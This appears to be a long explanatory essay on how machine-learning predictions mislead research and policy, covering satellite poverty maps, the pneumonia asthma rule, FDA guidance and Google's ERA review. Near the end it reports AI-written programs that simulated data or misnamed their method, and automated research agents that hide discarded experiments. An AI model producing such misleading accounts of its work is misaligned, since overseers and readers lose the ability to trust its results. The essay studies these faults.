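In the road example, the program overestimates district A by 1,000 people after the new road and is right about the other districts. A study that used its predictions would find that each new road brings in 1,000 people. Choosing at random which districts get roads would not help, because the road itself causes the error. *Remote Control* (Gordon, Ayers and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic example. A cash grant allows farmers to plant irrigated crops, which a satellite map misclassifies as forest, so the grant would seem to have saved trees.

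The remedy is again to measure a random sample, this time in both groups, and subtract the difference between the groups' errors from the estimated effect. Gordon and colleagues did this for a published study of small-scale gold mining and deforestation in Africa, using hand-labelled points. After the correction, the data no longer ruled out an effect of zero. The evidence that mining harms forests was therefore weaker than it had seemed, though mining may still harm them.

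Another common error makes good policies look less effective than they are. A program that minimises its average error tends to predict values too close to the average, so it overestimates the wealth of poor places and underestimates that of rich ones. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) show in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* that if predictions shrink all differences to a fraction *k* of their true size, the estimated effect of a policy shrinks to the same fraction. If *k* is 0.7, a policy that raises wealth by 10 points appears to raise it by 7, and a government might cancel it as too expensive for the result.

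They propose estimating *k* from older survey data and dividing by it, which needs no new measurements. That helps because the surveys cost millions of dollars, and new ones are unlikely after cuts to USAID, the American aid agency that funded them. But the method works only if the policy doesn't change the errors in some other way. For example, dividing the false effect of the road by 0.7 would increase it from 1,000 people to about 1,430.

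### Deciding who gets aid

An aid agency can't tell from a correct average which villages are poor. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on satellite images to predict household wealth in about 70,000 neighbourhoods across 38 African countries. The wealth scale ran from 0 (owning nothing on a list of items such as a television or a flush toilet) to 100 (owning everything on it). The network explained 75% of the variation in wealth, about as much as the best earlier models.

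For each neighbourhood, the researchers calculated a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Half of these ranges were wider than 28.7 points. Around the average neighbourhood, a range that wide stretches from households with basic floors and few possessions to households with televisions and refrigerators. Of the neighbourhoods below a poverty line of 20 points, the network placed 20% above it, so they would have missed out on aid. It also misclassified 13% of the neighbourhoods above the line as below it.

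The researchers let the system decline to answer. They compare its predictions with survey results that the network has not seen, separately for neighbourhoods above and below the line, and widen the ranges until wrong answers are rare enough in both groups. Neighbourhoods whose whole range is below the line get aid immediately, those whose whole range is above it get none, and surveyors visit the rest. In simulations, this delivered substantially more aid to each eligible neighbourhood than other strategies, while keeping the share of wrongly excluded ones below a chosen limit.

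The limit holds on average across neighbourhoods like those in the survey data, but may not hold for a particular village. A type of village that the network consistently misjudges could lose out every time. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) combined satellite images with mobile phone records in Sri Lanka and found signs of this problem. Errors were 10.8% higher in communities that differed from their neighbours, such as a poor settlement in a prosperous area.

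Their map found 83% of the poorest quarter of communities, compared with 45% for a map based only on lights at night. "Poorest" here refers to an index based largely on housing and possessions in the 2012 census. A family can own a television and still be unable to afford enough food, so the researchers compared the index with official estimates of poverty based on what households consume. Only 17 of the 25 poorest areas by consumption were also among the 25 poorest by the index, so a program that predicted the index perfectly would have missed the other eight.

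## A readable rule about pneumonia that fitted the data and was dangerous in use

In medicine, mistaking a predictor for a cause can send a sick person home. In the mid-1990s, researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to cut the cost of treating pneumonia by identifying patients who could safely recover at home on antibiotics. One of their programs produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule fitted the hospital records and any doctor could understand it, but using it to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous.

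### The patients and the rules

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. About 11% of the patients died in hospital. The records covered 46 variables, such as age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers built eight kinds of model from the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

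One of the eight was a set of if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) give two examples in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*: a patient under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood is at low risk, and a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 is at high risk. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side. The finished sets in the 1997 comparison averaged 204 rules, so a doctor who could easily read any one rule would have struggled to work out their combined effect.

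The rules' recommendations depended heavily on how the score weighted mistakes. Ambrosino and colleagues first counted both kinds of mistake equally. The resulting rules classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but only because they put 99% of them in the low-risk group, where 422 died. When the researchers counted a death in the low-risk group as 30 times as bad as the opposite mistake, the rules put 35% of patients in that group, and 15 of these 1,521 died. This met the doctors' target death rate of about 1%, although the rules now classified only 45% of all patients correctly.

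The eight models in the 1997 comparison performed almost equally well. Among the 30% of patients that each model rated as lowest risk, fewer than 1.5% died. Cooper and colleagues estimated that reliably detecting a difference between logistic regression, the standard statistical method, and one of the other models would take about 450,000 patients on average.

Neither of these papers prints the asthma rule. It became famous through *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Rich Caruana had worked on the original project. According to that paper, doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients.

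### How treatment can reverse a risk

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without. It sends most of those with asthma to intensive care and most of the others to an ordinary ward. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Died in intensive care | Died on an ordinary ward | Died in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 54 of 900 (6%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 74 of 1,000 (7.4%) |
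| No asthma | 4 of 100 (4%) | 108 of 900 (12%) | 112 of 1,000 (11.2%) |

Patients with asthma die more often than other patients both in intensive care and on the ward, but less often overall, because most of them get the better treatment. A program fitted only to data on asthma and death will correctly link asthma to a lower death rate.

If the hospital then trusts the rule and puts all 1,000 patients with asthma on the ordinary ward, about 200 of them will die instead of 74. Even more could die if it sends them home. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor, here the treatment, differs between the groups and distorts the comparison.

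The example assumes that patients in intensive care were initially no sicker than similar patients on the ward. In practice, doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care, so death rates there can be higher even when the treatment helps. Splitting the records by treatment would therefore not be enough to show the true risks.

Caruana and colleagues do not report how many patients with asthma went to intensive care or how many died, so their explanation rests on what the project's members knew about hospital practice. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A third possible explanation is that doctors admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, but admitted others only when it was severe. Because the records covered only admitted patients, the asthma group would then have had milder pneumonia on average.

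If early care explains the low death rate, a patient with asthma who arrives early might do fairly well at home, but if intensive care explains it, the same patient could die there. The rule fits both explanations equally well. Records of each patient's treatment and of how long they had been ill would help to tell them apart.

### Why held-out patients could not reveal the error

The 4,352 test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and doctors had treated both groups with the same habits. In the invented example, another 2,000 patients would again show death rates of about 7.4% and 11.2%, and the rule would pass. A corrected rule that treated asthma as a danger would score worse.

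Testing in more hospitals would not necessarily have exposed the error either. The 78 hospitals were already spread over 23 states, and testing at a new one can reveal it only if that hospital treats patients with asthma differently.

Whether the rule is right depends on how it is used. In later slides titled *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls a model with the same pattern good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die if hospitals treat them as before, which in the example is 74 in 1,000 for patients with asthma. A doctor considering withholding intensive care needs to know how many would die without it, which is 200 in 1,000.

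Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this gap in 1997. Using their predictions to decide who could stay at home required assuming that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Asthma is a clear case where that assumption can fail. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would test it, but the researchers considered this unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. They suggested randomising the doctors instead, so that only some would see the model's predictions, and comparing their patients' outcomes.

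The project's second set of records included people whom doctors had treated at home. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used these records to predict death, severe complications and some emergency admissions to intensive care. Following their best neural network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, and five of those 394 (1.3%) had a bad outcome. Doctors had sent 280 home, of whom five (1.8%) had a bad outcome. Using the network seems to keep more people out of hospital at no extra risk, and the researchers estimated that this could save the United States about $1.5 billion a year.

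But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. The evidence is better for advice to admit patients. The network would have admitted 18 patients whom doctors had sent home, and three of them did badly. Those three were at home, so this result doesn't depend on guessing what would have happened under different care, though 18 patients are very few.

The 2005 paper also cites a controlled trial with 1,743 patients in which clinicians received a model's predictions of mortality. These clinicians used fewer hospital resources, and their patients' well-being did not suffer. A trial like this could have caught the asthma error if it had included enough patients with asthma, because it measures what happens to patients after their treatment changes.

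### What the readable models cost

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that the researchers could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the networks without the asthma variable, but worried about similar errors that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received especially careful treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and no one would have known. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could find the weight for asthma and change it.

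People often cite this decision as an example of giving up accuracy for readability. Accuracy here means the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with a bad outcome than to a random patient without one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the second set of records, the best neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77, which looks like a large loss.

Most of that gap was avoidable. The rule learner, with 35 rules, scored 0.85 on the same patients, which was not statistically significantly different from the neural network's score. Logistic regression had scored 0.83 when it was trained on half as many patients, and the researchers suspected that its method of choosing variables had caused its lower score with the full training set. On the larger set of hospital records, Caruana and colleagues put the neural networks' advantage over logistic regression at only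 about 0.02.

### Seeing an effect and changing it

The 2015 paper applied a newer kind of model to the original 14,199 patients. It adds up separate effects, one for each variable and a few for pairs of variables, so a doctor can look at a graph of each effect. A much simplified version might look like this:

```python
def risk_score(p):
    return (-2.2 + age_effect(p.age)
                 + cancer_effect(p.cancer)
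                 - 0.5 * p.asthma)
```

The score is the logarithm of the odds of dying, and 1/(1 + exp(−score)) converts it to a probability. A score of −2.2 means a risk of 10%. If the other effects are zero, an asthma effect of −0.5 lowers the score to −2.7 and the risk to 6%. The −0.5 is invented, but asthma also lowered the predicted risk in the real model. That model had 56 effects and reached 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

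A doctor who spots the problem can set the asthma effect to zero, which returns the predicted risk to 10%, or change it to +0.5, which raises the risk to 15%. The records contain too little about what happens to asthma patients without special care to show which value is right, so the choice is a medical judgement. The edited model would probably do worse than the original when tested on held-out patients.

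Changing the finished model is also different from deleting the asthma column and retraining. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a variable can change the remaining effects, because variables are correlated. The retrained model might attribute part of asthma's misleading effect to wheezing or chronic lung disease, where it would be harder to recognise.

In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive treatment. Caruana's 2022 slides add heart disease. The researchers in the 1990s had found one dangerous pattern by reading the rules. They missed at least two others, for chest pain and heart disease, because the rule learner had produced no rules about them, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications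 Such As Health Care*, an abstract of a talk by Caruana.

Some of the graphs showed quirks in the records. About 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because the database used zero for any normal or missing value. It contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, so no patient data supported the curve over that range.

Other details were harder to interpret. The risk jumped slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in activity or insurance. For the second, they suggested that doctors might treat people over 85 differently, or that the jump could be an artefact. A reader can think of a plausible explanation for almost any bump in a curve, but the graph alone won't show whether it is true.

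Readers are most likely to spot a misleading pattern when it contradicts medical knowledge. The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma is bad for the lungs. The model also linked cancer to higher risk, as doctors would expect. Treatment could have distorted the size of that effect too, for example if doctors treated some cancer patients less aggressively, but a reader who agrees with the direction has little reason to check the size.

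### Do visible models help people notice mistakes?

The pneumonia researchers were specialists looking for problems. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps ordinary people use it. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total and registered their hypotheses before each one.

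Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only the apartment's details and the predicted price. The simplest formula started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

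In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practiced on ten apartments, then judged ten ordinary ones followed by two odd ones. The last apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The model valued the two extra bathrooms at $700,000, although few buyers would pay that much for them. Participants who could see the formula had enough information to spot the problem.

People who saw the short formula were better at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw a longer model with its formula hidden, even though following it exactly would have made their estimates more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula corrected the inflated price less than people who did not see one (p = 0.003). A control group that saw no model gave lower and more sensible prices.

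The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The result was the same. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they learned about the model. This time, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how well they corrected its mistakes.

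The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, half saw a warning that the odd apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula corrected the model less than those who didn't, as before. With the warning, both groups corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

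These experiments are good evidence that showing people a formula does not automatically help them catch its errors. They are weaker evidence about doctors, because the participants were laypeople recruited online, they were paid a flat amount regardless of how accurate their estimates were, and nobody's health was at stake. A doctor may know far more about asthma than the participants knew about apartments, but may also have less time.

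The participants also judged one apartment after another, while the pneumonia researchers who caught the asthma rule examined the model itself and asked what could go wrong. A visible formula is probably more useful for examining a model than for judging individual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that their model gave bathrooms a large weight, so they knew it would make a bad prediction for an apartment with too many of them. A hospital could likewise have specialists study a model before anyone uses it and invent patients who should expose its faults.

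### Believing that one understands

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue that AI tools can lead scientists to think they understand more than they do. Scientists may believe they can explain something when they can only predict it. They may also mistake the hypotheses that suit the tool for all possible hypotheses, or wrongly believe that the tool is free of any point of view.

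The pneumonia project illustrates the first two of these dangers. Someone who read that asthma lowers the risk might have invented a biological reason, perhaps that asthma medicines protect the lungs, and felt the rule explained something. Anyone who assumed the learned rules covered everything in the records would have overlooked chest pain and heart disease.

But this does not mean that readable models make the problem worse. A doctor can dispute the statement that asthma lowers the risk, look up how hospitals treat such patients and remove the rule. If an opaque model had the same error, the doctor would have no such specific statement to dispute. The apartment experiments are also little evidence that readable models make people overconfident. In the first, people who saw the short formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people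 with the longer hidden model. But they did not rely on it more, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

### When a doctor's review replaces the regulator's

US regulation gives readers an important role. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not oversee it as one. The FDA explains how it interprets the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance issued on 29 January 2026.

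To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines, and it must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

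For this last condition, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built the program, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected values for the patient. To avoid information overload, FDA asks developers to put the facts that matter most for the decision first. It does not consider the condition met when a decision is critical and urgent, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. It also mentions automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions.

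It isn't clear whether a program that helps decide which pneumonia patients to admit would qualify. FDA says it does not intend to enforce its device rules for software that estimates the risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, if a professional reviews the result. But it would regulate software that predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements to guide an immediate increase in care. Deciding whether to admit a pneumonia patient or send them home falls somewhere between the two. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

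The apartment experiments support several of these recommendations. People did worse when a formula distracted them and better when a message pointed out an unusual case. The experiments give much less support to the idea that a person who can review a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. FDA says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases".

A developer could also follow the recommendations and still hide the asthma problem. The description could truthfully state that the rules came from 9,847 patients in 78 hospitals and performed well on 4,352 others. The FDA suggests describing the data so that professionals can judge whether it represents their own patients, and gives examples such as disease conditions, collection sites, sex and ethnicity. The examples do not include how doctors treated the patients in the data, which a reader would need to know to doubt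 the asthma rule.

Developers could add that information and measure whether reviews work. They could plant a dangerous rule in a program, give doctors the program with realistic cases and the usual amount of time, and count how many object before the simulated patient goes home. If most doctors miss the rule, the opportunity to review the program is a weak reason to exempt it from oversight.

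## Google's program search for scientific software, and what its referees asked

A doctor may have only a few minutes to review a program's advice about a patient, but journal referees have weeks and can ask the developers for more evidence. In May 2026, *Nature* published a paper on Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system that writes scientific software, along with the referees' reports and Google's replies. The *Peer Review File* lists nine referees, but four of them worked on a colleague's report, so it contains five separate reviews.

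### How ERA decides which program to extend

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, which uses a language model to search for programs. The user supplies the task, some data and the code that scores a solution. ERA keeps every program in a tree that links each rewritten version to the program it came from, and can return to any of them later.

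At each step, ERA extends the program with the highest value of

rank + *c* × (1/*n*) × √*N* / (1 + *V*)

The rank is the program's position among all programs so far, ordered by score. Using ranks instead of scores lets the same formula work for different tasks. *V* is the program's visit count, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 each time the model extends the program or one of its descendants. *N* is the sum of all the programs' visits, and *n* is the number of programs. The constant *c* determines how strongly ERA favours programs it has rarely tried. Google set it to 1 after tuning it on 16 data-science competitions.

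Suppose ranks run from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best, and the tree has 100 programs and 600 visits. The best program has had 29 visits, so its value is 1 + 0.008 = 1.008. The eleventh-best program is new and has a value of 0.899 + 0.122 = 1.021, so ERA would extend it first. If the rewrite turns out badly, the extra visit lowers the eleventh-best program's value to about 0.98, and the best program is ahead again.

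Users can also add ideas to the prompt. Google's researchers often gave ERA a summary of a published method or asked it to combine two methods.

### Forty ways to combine cell data

One of ERA's tasks was "batch integration", a problem from genetics. Biologists can measure which genes are active in each of thousands of cells, but cells of the same type can look different when they come from different laboratories or donors. A batch integration program should remove these differences between batches while keeping the real differences between cell types.

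ERA's best program does roughly this:

```python
def integrate(cells, batch):
    cells = combat(scale(log(cells)), batch)
    points = main_components(cells, 100)
    near = nearest_in_each_batch(points, batch, 10)
    return closest(near, 50)
```

`combat` runs ComBat, an older published method that adjusts each gene's measurements so that the batches match better. The next line reduces each cell to 100 numbers. For each cell, the program then finds the ten most similar cells in every batch and keeps the 50 most similar overall. The idea of searching each batch separately comes from BBKNN, another published method, which Google had asked ERA to implement. ERA added ComBat on its 429th attempt. The researchers added and removed this step by hand and confirmed that it was critical to the improvement, both in ERA's program and in the original BBKNN software.

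The code is short enough for a specialist to question. With more than five batches, for example, the last line discards some of the links the code has just found, and a cell could lose all its links to a distant batch. BBKNN searches each batch separately to avoid this.

Google tested the programs on OpenProblems, a public benchmark with six datasets and about 1.7 million human and mouse cells. The benchmark uses 13 measures, some of how well the batches mix and others of how well biological differences survive. The overall score is the average of all 78 results, and a program gets zero for any result it fails to produce. The search used a separate dataset of healthy human cells, with 20,000 cells for improving programs and another 20,000 for choosing between repeated runs. OpenProblems is therefore a good held-out test, and its mouse data also make it partly an out-of-distribution test.

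Google tried 87 methods, and 40 of them scored higher than every published method on the leaderboard. Of those 40, 29 combined two earlier methods. The best program, described above, scored 14% higher than ComBat, the previous leader. Google reports how many methods it tried, so the count of 40 is not a selection effect. However, many of the 40 share components, so they are not independent discoveries. The 14% may be slightly inflated because that program was the best of many on the test data.

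Referee 9, who reviewed only this task, agreed that ERA had improved the score but called most of the gains minimal and the largest one modest. The referee would have preferred a completely new approach over a combination of old ones.

Repeated runs also varied more than Google's reply to the referees suggests. Google called its runs "highly reproducible", with scores varying by around 5%, but the worst of the three BBKNN runs produced only 30 of the 78 results. Aygün and colleagues say that they did not select against programs that ran out of memory or time, because the search used only 20,000 cells. A program can therefore do well in the search and still fail on the much larger datasets that biologists need it for.

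### Forecasting a season that was already over

For its second main result, Google used ERA to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions. Every week, research teams send the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) such forecasts for 52 states and territories, covering the current week and the next three. The CDC combines them into an ensemble forecast, which has usually been hard to beat.

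Forecasters give ranges as well as single numbers. The penalty for an 80% range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the true number falls outside it. A range of 100 to 200 admissions has a penalty of 100 if the true number is 150, and 300 if it is 220. The weighted interval score combines these penalties for ranges of different widths, and a lower score is better.

Google ran a new search for every two weeks of the 2024–25 season. Each search chose a program by its forecasts for six past weeks and then tested it on the next three. The programs had an average score of 26, compared with 29 for the CDC ensemble.

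Google made these forecasts retrospectively, using figures as they stood on 1 May 2025, while the other teams had made theirs in advance from the figures available each week. Hospitals often correct their reports. If a state first reports 80 admissions and later corrects that to 100, a team forecasting at the time would have started from 80, and ERA from 100. Aygün and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored this difference. The revisions may account for some of ERA's lead, but the published scores don't show how much.

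The claim that 14 models beat the ensemble comes from a separate test on forecasts from only three weeks in April 2025. The best of the 14 scored 11.63 and the ensemble 12.85 (lower is better). The approach that won over the whole season scored 14.39 in those weeks. Google told the referees that it had chosen the weeks blindly and that they happened to be bad ones for that approach. This is plausible, but the result also shows how much a ranking can change over three weeks. The best of the 14 had come second on the earlier weeks used for selection, so its success was probably not just luck.

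A researcher who had built both kinds of software made the same distinction in a blog post, *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), soon after the preprint came out. The post takes the gains on cell data seriously but warns that models that did well on historical data have often failed in real time, when reports arrive late, incomplete or wrong.

Google has since forecast a season as it happened, and Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that its forecasts had the best season-averaged accuracy for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. Forecasts made in advance cannot benefit from later corrections, so this is much better evidence that ERA can produce useful forecasting software. However, this is Google's own account, and it doesn't validate the 14 earlier models. For the new season, Google planned to use a single program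 for each disease instead of writing a new one every two weeks.

### Which requests Google met

The referees' requests had mixed results:

| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Report the computing cost | Met |
| Show the actual COVID-19 forecasts | Met |
| Compare ERA with simply sampling many programs | Met in the second revision |
| Repeat runs and test which components matter | Partly met |
| Release the code for the search | Partly met |
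| Discuss failures | Promised as a new section, which the revised preprint lacks |
| Compare ERA with AlphaEvolve | Refused as beyond the paper's scope |
| Use the latest time-series leaderboard | Refused, but Google dropped its claim to be state of the art |

One search on the cell data tried 500 programs, each using about 20,000 tokens (pieces of text that the language model reads or writes) and eight minutes of computing. The total was about 10 million tokens and 67 hours of computing, but Google finished each search in about seven hours by running programs in parallel.

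Referee 5 asked whether the tree search was needed, since a language model might do just as well with many independent attempts. Google compared 128 programs from ERA with the best of 1,000 independent ones, using five language models on the cell data and a flu forecasting task. ERA won nine of the ten comparisons. In two of the nine, both with Claude Sonnet 4.6, its lead was smaller than the typical variation between runs. The scores also come from the data used to choose programs, and each is the best of three experiments. The tree search therefore seems to help with most models, but a held-out test would give stronger evidence.

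Google had several reasons for not updating the time-series results. The benchmark's organisers had changed the data and scoring after the experiments. Newer versions of Gemini might have been trained on the test data. The referee also wanted scores for predicted ranges, but ERA's program predicted single numbers, so Google would have had to run a new search. These are fair reasons for not repeating the experiment, but they don't justify calling an old result state of the art. Referee 1 objected again in the second round, and Google removed the claim.

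The revised text softens other claims, changing "superhuman" performance to "expert-level" and a "revolutionary" acceleration of science to a "significant" one. It also distinguishes between improving predictive software and making scientific discoveries, but still describes ERA as the first system to beat human performance on a wide range of scientific problems.

The referees' most lasting disagreement was about the code. Google first released only programs that ERA had written, and later added a basic version of the search. Referee 4 got a simple example running after changing one line. Referee 7 thought the code was sufficient but had not tried to run it. Referee 6 was "extremely concerned" because the release lacked the prompts, scoring code and set-ups for the six scientific tasks. The file contains no reply to Referee 6 or Referee 9. Referee 1 still recommended against publication after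 the first revision, partly because of the broad claims about solving scientific problems.

### Who writes the score

Referee 1 pointed out that five of the six tasks were predictive modelling, which tests engineering more than scientific discovery. The sixth was to write a program for calculating difficult integrals. Google gave ERA 19 integrals that a standard routine had got wrong and tested the resulting program on 19 others. It came within 3% of the true answer on 17 of them. People had supplied the correct answers, so there was little doubt about what the score measured.

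In most of science, someone has to invent the score for judging programs, and Referee 1 asked Google to explain how. Google agreed that this takes scientific creativity and added an example from physics. The researchers wanted a formula for the radiation from cosmic strings, which are hypothetical cracks in space left over from the early universe. They scored each candidate by how closely it matched a precise numerical calculation at random settings. They add that users may have to revise a score when a program scores well but misses the real goal.

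When Google used ERA to model brain activity in a simulated zebrafish, the search first found programs that predicted well by using statistical shortcuts. It recovered the true mechanism only after the researchers gave it the brain's wiring diagram. They could tell the shortcuts from the mechanism because they knew how the simulation worked. With a real fish, they might have had only the programs' scores to judge by.

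Referee 9 had a similar worry about the cell data. The benchmark rewards programs for keeping cell types apart, but the labels for those types come partly from other software rather than from a source known to be correct. Some differences between batches may also be real, for instance when the batches come from different patients. A program that removes those differences can get a better score while deleting what a biologist wants to study. If a disease makes one gene more active, and all the sick patients are in one batch and all the healthy ones in another, making the batches match would hide the effect of the disease. ERA cannot correct this by searching for longer, because the search assumes the score is correct.

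### What the referees could establish

Referee 1 called ERA's output "generally interpretable and verifiable by human experts". Referee 3 disagreed, arguing that people can inspect the programs but may struggle to understand them or justify their correctness. Google replied that anyone can read and run every line, and that language models are good at explaining complex code.

Google is right that the code can be inspected, but inspection may not find the errors. In the apartment experiments, people who could see a model's formula were no better at correcting its mistakes. An explanation from a language model is not an independent check if a similar model wrote the program.

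Aygün and colleagues had experts read many of the programs to check whether they followed the instructions. Of 33 programs for the cell data, two used a different method from the one requested, including a supposed version of LIGER that was based on ComBat. The blog post describes one forecasting program as a neural network that models how infection spreads between states. But the experts found that the program named after that design uses decision trees to predict admissions from earlier admissions. Someone who relied on the name would credit the forecasts to a theory of transmission that the program doesn't contain.

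According to the inspection notes, one program that was supposed to use genetic and wastewater data made "mock" requests for outside data, and another simulated the behavioural data it was meant to use. The experts still marked both as following their instructions. Both programs had the requested structure, but invented data can't show whether wastewater helps to predict admissions. None of the referees' reports mentions these notes.

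The referees were better placed to check the forecasts. Referee 7 knew that a program can sometimes score well by predicting low, nearly constant numbers, and asked to see the predictions plotted against actual admissions. Google added the plots and described the new forecasts as better at following non-linear changes. To the referee, however, the best program's forecasts appeared to be straight lines, with narrow ranges that usually contained the true number. Readers can check this in the plots. Straight lines can work very well for a few weeks, but they would miss a sudden turn in an epidemic.

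Referee 7 also asked for the dates of every test. The resulting table includes forecasts from as late as 31 May 2025, although the paper says it used data available on 1 May. The outcomes for the last forecasts must therefore have come from later data. The paper doesn't explain this, and no referee raised it in the second round.

The referees' expertise also limited the review. According to Referee 1's report, public health, neuroscience and cell biology were outside its reviewers' expertise, and Referee 5 was not a specialist in any of the applications. Referee 7 provided the detailed review of the COVID-19 results, and Referee 9 provided the specialist review of the cell data, which was two paragraphs long. No referee reports running any of the 40 cell programs or the 14 forecasting models. Referee 4 noted in the first round that the released solutions could not be run directly.

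A referee can use this material to establish whether the test data were separate from the search data, whether the comparison was fair and whether the claims go beyond the results. A specialist can also recognise a misleading score. But a referee who doesn't run the program has to trust the reported numbers, and even running it would not show how many searches the researchers tried or what they left out. A referee would need the search logs to find that out.

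Google's own scientists and their collaborators carried out most of the further uses that Google describes. Dorfman and Brenner count eight manuscripts, on subjects from carbon dioxide to retail sales. The manuscripts show that ERA is useful to people who know it well, but they are not independent replications.

An outsider could check the best cell program without repeating the search, because its full code is in the paper's supplement. They could choose several datasets published after Google's experiments, run the program and ComBat on each, and compare the results. Ideally, the datasets would include a disease whose effect on certain genes is already known, so they could check whether that effect remains after the program removes the differences between batches.

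## AI systems that run a whole study: auditing the record as well as the paper

When Google's researchers used ERA, they chose the task, supplied the data and the scoring code, and wrote the paper themselves. Other systems need little more than a description of a research problem. They propose a hypothesis, write code to test it, run the code, decide which results to keep and write the paper, so people may never see the experiments the paper leaves out. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems for four kinds of research fault. They also had a language model look for these faults, and it did about as well as chance when given only the finished papers.

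### From a prompt to a paper

One of the two systems, Agent Laboratory, searches the literature, writes a plan, prepares the data, runs experiments, interprets the results and writes a report. People can comment at any stage, but the system can also run without them. The other, The AI Scientist v2, first writes an "idea file" describing the experiments it will run. It then explores a tree of experiments, much as ERA explores a tree of programs.

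Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 choose among their results using a component called the reward function, which evaluates a whole attempt, including the plan, the code and the results. In Agent Laboratory, it gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1, while in The AI Scientist v2, it compares several attempts and picks one. ERA instead ranks programs by a number that human-written code computes.

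Papers from systems like these have already passed peer review at workshops of ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, and at the main ACL 2025 conference on language processing. People helped with these papers to varying degrees.

### An invented task with a known answer

A language model may remember published benchmarks and their solutions, so Luo and colleagues invented a task. Each example is a row of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts some rows and rejects the rest. Written in Python, a rule might look like this:

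```python
def accept(row):
    return (count(row, "triangle") == 3
            and row[3].colour == "red"
            and count(row, "square") % 2 == 0)
```

This rule accepts a row if it has exactly three triangles, its fourth symbol is red (Python counts from 0) and it has an even number of squares. Other rules depend on which shape comes first. The systems had no access to the rule and had to develop a method that learns from labelled rows to classify new ones.

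The data consisted of training data to learn from, validation data for comparing versions of a method, and test data that researchers are supposed to use only once, at the end. Because the researchers had written the rules and the labels, they knew how well a legitimate method could do.

### Choosing the datasets

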